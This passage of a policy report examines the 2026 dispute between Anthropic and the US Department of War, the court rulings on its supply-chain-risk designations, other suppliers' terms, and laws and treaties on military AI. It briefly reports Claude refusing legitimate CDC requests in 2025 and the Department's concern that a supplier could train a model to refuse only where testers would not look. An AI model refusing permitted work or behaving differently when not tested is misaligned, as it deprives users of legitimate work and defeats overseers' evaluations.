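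Anthropic's exceptions were also narrow. The Department could still use Claude to help find targets as long as a person approved each attack, and one of the main worries about AI in targeting is that people will approve attacks too hurriedly.

### The Department's case against them

The Department's main argument is that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful use, because Congress and the president answer to voters, who cannot remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

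A supplier's veto would be dangerous if a commander needed an answer quickly, such as during a missile attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied under oath that the company had sought any role in approving operations. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, she said it had offered a clause stating that the licence "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

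Those accounts can both be true. Anthropic may have meant the call as a favour, so that it could relax a limit in an emergency, while Michael heard a company asking to be consulted during a battle. Even with the disclaimer, the contract would have kept the two prohibitions, which the Department also opposed.

Thayer (2026) puts the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on, because commanders are then unsure what they can rely on.

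The Department also worries that a model might refuse requests. Even if a model answers all 3,000 requests in a realistic test, its refusal rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a headquarters that sends 10,000 requests a day would get about ten refusals a day. A supplier that wanted to block a particular use could also train the model to refuse only in situations the testers were unlikely to try.

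The government's lawyers repeatedly cited refusals from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from a health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicates that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The incident is fair evidence that a model trained for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, but it provides little evidence about Claude Gov, which the CDC was not using.

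This argument would apply to any supplier, since other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. The government's lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining claim was that the Department could no longer trust Anthropic.

Distrust would justify buying a different model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to one. The government therefore had to explain why it did more than end the contract, and both courts examined that decision.

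### Why the courts split

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

| | Section 3252 in California | Section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
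| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of procedural errors | Harmful | Harmless |
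| Result | The court blocked the designation permanently | The designation stands |

Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of sabotaging Claude once the Department had it. The Department had also tested each version before use, and did not explain in its record why those tests were inadequate. It relied essentially on a four-page memo in which Michael complained that the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by imposing the penalties without first giving the company a chance to respond. She confirmed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

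In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works when it deliberately trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. RedState quotes Katsas as writing that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but the majority read the statute as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its intentions.

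Judge Lin stressed that the usage policy was only a contract and that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. The majority relied instead on training, which happens before the Department receives anything, so Anthropic's lack of access afterwards was no defence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas had raised the same concern at a hearing in May, saying that the model "is still unpredictable".

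The two statutes are worded differently, which explains why one designation could be upheld and the other could not, but not why the courts disagreed about the Department's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rest on the same facts and record. Michael's memo supports either conclusion about motive, since he named both the contract terms and the company's public statements as reasons the risk had grown.

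Lin's explanation fits the public announcements better. A ban on all business between Anthropic and any military contractor is hard to understand as a response to two clauses in one contract. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the order they reviewed, which covered the Department's systems and contractors' work for the Department.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The sentence is probably missing a "not", since that argument would support the majority.

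Under the majority's reading, any company that trains a model to refuse requests is manipulating it, even if the company has accepted every term the Department wants. The Secretary would still need to find a significant national security risk and follow the statute's procedures, but the majority treated missed procedural steps as harmless. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

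### The position in November 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company also accuses the majority of turning a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches "every government contractor".

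Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "any person", although the government can point out that the Department has used this power against only one American AI company.

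The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a prediction, and even if the full court rehears the case, it could reach the same result.

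For now, Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the Department can use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The Department has held to its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview reposted by Freedom Bunker, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Department's suppliers are mostly in that business.

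This is the best argument for doing more than ending one contract. If an arms company designs a missile with a tool whose owner forbids weapons work, the Department could lose the missile because of terms it never signed. But Michael's description does not match the reported terms. According to RedState, Anthropic permits the use of Claude for weapons development and refuses only lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He may have meant the stricter commercial terms that apply to some contractors. If so, the two sides could have solved much of the problem by extending the military terms to defence companies.

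### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department as Anthropic's talks were collapsing. It accepted use for any lawful purpose and negotiated some safeguards. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that these reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance, a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, deployment only in the cloud, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances working inside the Pentagon. The full contract is not public.

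On paper, OpenAI may have obtained limits close to the two that Anthropic lost its contract over, but their effect depends on the exact wording. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds nothing to a promise to obey the law, while banning surveillance that the law allows would contradict the "any lawful purpose" standard. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the business to OpenAI, called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff.

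Two of the reported safeguards do not depend on legal wording. A model that runs only in a data centre cannot steer a drone that has lost its radio link, though it could still choose the drone's target before launch. Engineers inside the Pentagon might notice a forbidden use that Anthropic, which could not see the Department's prompts, would have missed. How much they notice depends on which systems the Department lets them see, and it is unconfirmed whether they can report a concern to their employer when the details are secret.

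Less is known about Google and xAI. The Department told Anthropic that to join GenAI.mil it had to allow all lawful uses, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are both on that platform. Both companies have therefore probably accepted the same standard, but it is unconfirmed whether either negotiated exceptions. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Department's other suppliers had never raised concerns like his. Some employees of OpenAI and Google have raised such concerns, in a brief they filed in a personal capacity in support of Anthropic.

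| Supplier | Standard for military use | Limits on top of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the designation | All uses that its military terms did not prohibit | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Any lawful purpose | Reported limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons; cloud only; engineers on site |
| Google | Probably all lawful uses | Unconfirmed |
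| xAI | Probably all lawful uses | Unconfirmed |

### Google's pledge and Microsoft's withdrawal

Google once had a stricter rule than any of these. In June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on aims including national security. Google's principles still mention human oversight and international law. In December 2025, Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

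Google's weapons pledge was its own policy, so the company could drop it without anyone's permission. A customer with a contract can at least object to new terms, but the people the pledge might have protected had no contract with Google and no way to enforce it.

Microsoft is a rare example of a large supplier that has cut off part of its service to a military. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, said that a review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

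Microsoft could act because the data was on its own servers. It could see from its business records what storage and services the ministry was paying for, and it did not read the ministry's files. Anthropic had nothing similar for Claude Gov.

But journalists with inside sources, not Microsoft, uncovered the surveillance, and their reporting prompted the company's second review. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that Israel's military had used Microsoft's products to harm people in Gaza, and the company admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft. The company also kept other work for the Israeli government, including in cybersecurity.

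### Can contracts replace public governance?

Soon after the March designations, Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government wrote that a supplier's terms cannot limit how a military uses its AI. She argues that companies such as Anthropic wrote limits into their usage policies because public institutions had left a gap. In her view, existing law does not deal adequately with domestic AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. She adds that Directive 3000.09 is only internal policy, and that neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm to civilians from AI that helps choose targets.

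The evidence since then mostly supports her. Anthropic's limits applied only to people who used Claude, and the Department could turn to a supplier with different terms. Nobody has confirmed whether the Department ever wanted to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, so the limits may have prevented nothing. OpenAI and the Department also negotiated their deal quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress, so citizens cannot tell what protection they gained.

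A supplier also chooses whom its terms protect. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. An American company may have commercial and political reasons to leave foreigners out, but a Briton or a German whose messages end up in the system has no say in the contract.

Ending the contract can also harm allies. The UK Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, according to Rosen, and NATO partners may have built Claude into shared systems. If the US government requires Claude's removal, these allies may have to pay for a replacement because of a dispute they had no part in.

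Rosen's argument is weaker if it means contracts do no good. A company can change its terms in days, while a law may take years, and Microsoft's withdrawal had an effect even if the customer moved elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal also made public an argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Department had been conducting by email. Public rules are also not always stricter than suppliers' terms. In the January memorandum, an official who answers to an elected president publicly directed the Department to remove suppliers' limits.

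Public rules would still need contracts to carry them out. For example, if Congress required a person to approve every attack that a language model helped to plan, the Department would have to write into each agreement that the supplier must provide logs of who approved what. But every supplier would face the same requirement, so the Department could not avoid it by choosing the supplier with the least restrictive terms.

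## Which laws and outside bodies can enforce safety in military AI?

A public rule on military AI works only if somebody enforces it. To enforce it, an outside body needs the right to see how a military uses a system, and the power to stop that use and penalise anyone who disobeys. Regulators are gaining such powers over civilian AI, but most of the laws that grant them exclude the armed forces.

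### The military exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed general law on AI. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them.

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for excluding military AI. The first is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, which limits what the EU can legislate but leaves each state free to pass its own rules. The second is that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This reason is less convincing, because the law of armed conflict governs attacks and has few rules on engineering. It requires an attacker to verify a target but, unlike the Act's rules for high-risk civilian systems,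 does not require a supplier to check its training data or build in logs.

Secrecy is a more practical reason. Suppliers must register many high-risk systems in a public database, where an enemy could read about them. But the Act puts police and border systems in a non-public part of the database, so lawmakers could have done the same for at least some military systems.

Many systems have both civilian and military users. Suppose a company sells an army and a fire service software that finds damaged buildings in satellite pictures. Because the software is not exclusively military, the company must meet any duties the Act sets for it, although the army's own use stays outside the Act. If the company sells only to the army, and the fire service borrows the software after an earthquake, the fire service must make sure the software complies with the Act.

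An army that buys a mixed product therefore benefits from tests and documents the supplier had to prepare anyway. But a supplier could avoid that work by making a separate version for armed forces, as Anthropic did in the United States with Claude Gov. It is less clear whether this would work for a general-purpose model, because the exemption mentions only AI "systems", and the Act has separate rules for models.

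The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 states that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The organisation's 1949 statute already excluded defence from its work, so the drafters had little choice. Governments also don't have to apply the convention when they protect national security interests, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

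In the United States, the White House budget office's rule on "high impact" AI exempts national security systems, but it still covers some Department of Defense systems. The exemption applies to weapons, intelligence work, the command of forces and systems critical to military missions, but not to routine business applications such as payroll, logistics and personnel. A Department tool that sorts promotion files may therefore fall under the rule, while a targeting tool does not. Even for the promotion tool, the Department would do most of the checking itself, and its chief AI officer could waive the rule's minimum practices.

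### The duty to review new weapons

The exemptions do not affect international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies whether or not AI is involved.

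More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan are not parties either. The US Department of Defense has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the review requirement for autonomous weapons.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and the protocol does not specify who should do it or how. The reviews are done by lawyers in the military services in the United States, and by a team of military lawyers at a defence ministry research centre in the United Kingdom. Many parties have never described a standing procedure, and no state has to publish its results. A ministry that skipped a review would breach the protocol, but other governments might never find out.

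Lawyers reviewing the hypothetical drone that might follow the wrong truck would first ask whether any treaty bans its bomb. They would then ask whether the operator can direct the drone at a particular military target, because the law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The answer depends on how often the vision software picks the wrong truck, so the lawyers need the testers' results. They might approve the drone only for areas without civilian traffic. Legal review is therefore one of the few points at which someone other than an engineer can restrict a weapon before it enters service.

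A legal review covers only the version of a weapon that the lawyers examined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, advised in a 2006 guide that states should also review modifications that change how an existing weapon functions. Fitting a larger battery to a drone probably doesn't change how it functions, but retraining its vision software may.

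The company could release updates faster than lawyers can review them. Suppose it releases a new version every 30 days, and one team needs 45 days to review each. In 360 days the company would release 12 versions, but the team would review only eight. Each approval would also arrive after the next version had come out. The army would have to fly an old version, fly an unreviewed one or hire more lawyers.

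A better solution is to decide in advance which changes need a new review. The lawyers could approve the drone for a list of vehicle types, a kind of terrain and a maximum error rate. If repeated tests showed that an update stayed within all three limits, it would need only a short check. An update that taught the drone to attack people would need a full review. This approach is only as reliable as the tests, and the Department of Defense recently cut its independent testing staff.

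It is also disputed whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. A tool that ranks buildings is not a weapon, and is arguably no more a "means of warfare" than a map is. But a headquarters that attacks whatever the tool ranks highest has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. The second reading better fits the article's purpose of catching unlawful effects before they happen, because under the first a state could review a bomb without ever examining the software that chooses its target.

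### The US defence bill for fiscal 2027

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the US Department of Defense. The version for fiscal 2027 could turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that neither a defence secretary nor the Department's Barrier Removal Board could set them aside.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's text would require weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to give operators adequate monitoring data. The committee based most of this on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

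Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the provision on human responsibility. The president's June memorandum had called for fewer barriers to rapid deployment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the memorandum by preventing the Department from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

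That probably overstates the amendment's effect. The directive has never required a person to approve each attack, and a commander could launch a swarm, let it choose its targets for an hour and meet the standard of "ultimate" responsibility by answering for the result. The amendment would still make it harder to remove the human-judgement standard altogether.

The Senate committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are much more common than accidents. If the drone locks on to friendly trucks 40 times and its operators abort 39 of the attacks, an accident record would contain one event and the repository 40. The House bill also has an incident-reporting programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee paired it with a framework for approving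 and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

#### Objections to the bill

The Senate text both restricts and encourages military AI. It urges the Department to "maximize uses" of AI and, according to the Arms Control Association, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It bans AI in nuclear launch decisions but not in choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to cover in a separate bill. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those other Democratic senators proposed. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the final act.

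The opposite objection is that statutes are slow to change. If Congress wrote today's review process into law and a better way of testing AI appeared next year, the Department might have to keep using the old one. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as an operator's ability to stop an attack, and letting the Department choose how to test for it.

Most of the recorded opposition to the bill was unrelated to AI. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 in June. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 on whether to start debate, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its version on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) gives the result as 216 to 212, but MeriTalk gives it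 as 219 to 206.

#### Where the bill stood in early December

Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December 2026. Government funding was due to run out after 11 December, and lawmakers were discussing whether to attach the bill to a stopgap funding measure, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, started the procedure for a vote on such a package on 3 December and said the text might come out over the weekend. The main dispute was still over money for the war with Iran.

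It is unconfirmed whether the AI provisions survived the negotiations between the two chambers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again with a new one. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so a new bill could contain stricter rules, but it would arrive months later.

The Senate bill would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, but the Department is already planning one without waiting for the law. On 3 December it published a memo with milestones for setting up such a command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command could therefore open before Congress has decided how people must stay in charge of its weapons.

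### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made promises to one another. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, and other states joined a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing states promised to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems rigorously and make sure people can switch them off.

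The declaration is not legally binding, and the revision dropped the February text's sentence on keeping people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. States found it easier to agree on a list of good practices that many ministries already claimed to follow. The declaration is therefore useful as a common vocabulary, but it provides no way to check whether a state's tests are any good.

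Support fell over time at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, according to Reuters. The signatories agreed on 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The United States and China declined to sign. The principles were no more binding than the Seoul blueprint, so the fall in support shows that some governments would promise little even when breaking the promise carried no penalty.

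### Votes at the United Nations

Support for new rules on autonomous weapons has held up better at the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament. The committee has voted on a resolution about such weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
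| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals hardly changed, but the requests became stronger. The 2023 resolution requested that the Secretary-General collect states' views, while the 29 October 2026 resolution called on states to negotiate rules. More than 160 governments were therefore willing to support negotiations. Over the same period, the United States went from voting in favour to voting against.

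China abstained in 2026, along with Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it would accept a binding treaty once conditions are right. A French researcher quoted in the article calls this position deliberately ambiguous. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament don't bind anyone, including the states that vote for them.

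### The Geneva review conference

Treaty talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than ten years. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

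The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the three could block it. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from using it to denounce the war in Ukraine.

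On 21 November, states agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Washington had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted negotiations to take one year. The agreed timetable is closer to what the campaigners wanted, but states have not settled whether the instrument will be binding, which mattered most to the campaigners.

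Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but Human Rights Watch accused the conference of putting off the problem. Both views are reasonable, since the convention's members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, and any of them can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or control, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The first ban would legally require a state to show that it can predict what its weapon will do, which engineers now judge privately. The second ban would apply no matter how accurate the weapon was.

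Supporters of a ban could leave the Geneva forum and write a treaty without the states that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties contain clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if they came to believe that drones gave an enemy an advantage. A consensus text is more likely to include the main producers, but they will want it to permit what they are already building.

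Neither route would necessarily affect tools like Maven. The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A tool that ranks buildings falls outside the talks if an officer approves each strike, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds.

### Who can inspect, stop or punish

| Instrument | Who can inspect a military system | Who can stop its use | Penalty |
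|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National regulators, but only if the system is not exclusively military | The same regulators, for civilian uses | Fines on companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover; none for exempt systems |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody, for defence | Nobody, for defence | None |
| US rule on high-impact AI | The agency that uses it; weapons are exempt | The agency | None specified |
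| Article 36 | The state's own reviewers | The state's own ministry | None specified for skipping a review |
| US defence bill, if enacted | The Department's testing office; congressional committees and auditors | The Department, or Congress by law or by refusing money | No fines in the reported AI provisions |
| Political Declaration and summit texts | Nobody from outside | Each state for itself | None |
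| General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Nobody, for autonomous weapons | Nobody, unless states agree on a new protocol | None so far |

Courts can act after an attack, but mostly on deliberate crimes. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched one knowing that the civilian harm would clearly be excessive. An officer who trusted a wrong database entry would probably have done neither. The court can normally act only if the suspect's country or the country where the attack happened has accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, which makes a prosecution over the school in Minab very unlikely.

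National courts differ on whether they will judge military strikes. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, treating the strike as a political question that judges should not decide. In 2022 a Dutch district court found the Dutch state liable for bombing a compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not shown that it had enough information to treat the compound as a military target. If other courts followed that reasoning, an army that kept no record of why its software recommended a building as a target could lose a case for that reason alone. The 2026 rulings on Anthropic concerned a supplier's rights, so they don't show whether courts would protect people near a target.

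American auditors can investigate the Department but cannot give it orders. The inspector general's review of civilian-harm work found a database that had no funding, but the inspector general had no power to fund it. Congress can do more. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have also promised intense oversight of the Department, including its contracts from the past two years, once they take over the committees in January. They could demand the waivers, test results and target logs that the public has not seen, and could try to withhold money for a particular system until they receive them. However, a president can veto such a condition, and Congress needs a two-thirds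 majority in both chambers to override the veto.

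## Is a military justified in putting speed before safety?

Outside bodies can do little to slow a military down, so armed forces mostly decide how long to test an AI system before using it. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, and considers slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That judgement is much more reasonable for some systems than for others.

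### The case for speed

Ukraine's air defence shows what an enemy can gain from delay. Ukraine had learned to shoot down about 90% of the cheap propeller-driven drones that Russia has launched since 2022, so Russia began building faster, jet-powered ones. According to military data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, Russia launched about 450 fast drones in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the extra speed can leave Ukrainian gun crews six seconds to react instead of about a minute.

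If Ukraine had begun a year of trials for a new interceptor in June, its crews would have waited until the summer of 2027 to use it. In the meantime, even an interceptor that brought down a fifth of August's fast drones would have stopped 570 of them. People die when equipment arrives late, but these deaths are easy to overlook because accident reports won't list a test schedule as the cause.

Test results also go out of date. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, said in 2024 that Ukrainians had told him a drone design typically lasts about four weeks before the enemy learns to counter it (Michigan Public (2024)). A six-month test would outlast six such designs. Schimpf sells weapons that he advertises as quick to update, so he benefits if people believe the figure, but it is hard to dispute that enemies learn to counter drones quickly.

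An army can also learn from field use what its trials missed. Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, had been in service for more than 15 years when Ukraine fired it in its 2023 offensive. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian jamming cut the shell's accuracy from 70% to 6%, citing an interview rather than firing records. Testers can jam a shell on a range, but they have to guess which methods the enemy will use.

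### Fast changes in Ukraine

Some of Ukraine's quick changes have worked very well. Jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone in the last few hundred metres of an attack. Ukrainian developers added software that keeps the drone flying towards the target the pilot chose. This raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

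These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to report good results. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be accurate enough for attacking a trench in an empty field, but not a truck parked beside a bus stop.

Other quick changes failed. In early July 2026, Ukraine's military invited manufacturers to test interceptors against Russia's jet-powered drones. Many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed into fields and forests. In mid-September, President Zelensky announced that an interceptor had hit a drone, though the interceptor's controls still needed work (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*). A week later, Katola reported that the Sting S interceptor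 was moving towards mass production after its first successes. Ukrainian air defences were still struggling to keep up at the start of October, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026).

Even in this emergency, Ukraine tested its interceptors, though it did so quickly. It found the control problem during tests over farmland, before it had built thousands of faulty interceptors.

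The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, had more basic problems. Only 25% of the drones launched in front-line tests, according to an internal German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw and Kyiv Post summarised. The drones also lacked the parts needed for three promised AI functions, including finding targets by sight. Ukraine had received roughly 2,000 drones of an earlier Helsing model, and about 40% of them were still in storage.

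Helsing rejected many of these findings. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, the company said Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use and ordered more than 1,000. The German ministry said its management had not approved the presentation. But Militarnyi's *WELT* describes a separate investigation by a German newspaper, which found a hit rate of 35.7% and attributed the misses mostly to faults such as unstable video, not to Russian air defences.

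If the 25% figure is right, the chance of two successful launches in a row was one in 16, so a single afternoon of testing under the same conditions would probably have been enough to find the problem.

Ukraine's experience is also mostly with drones that people fly. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. That share has probably grown since, but people were still making the decisions to attack. By 2025, more than 500 companies in Ukraine were making drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so Ukraine can drop a bad design more easily than a headquarters can replace the one targeting system it relies on.

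### Safety as part of military strength

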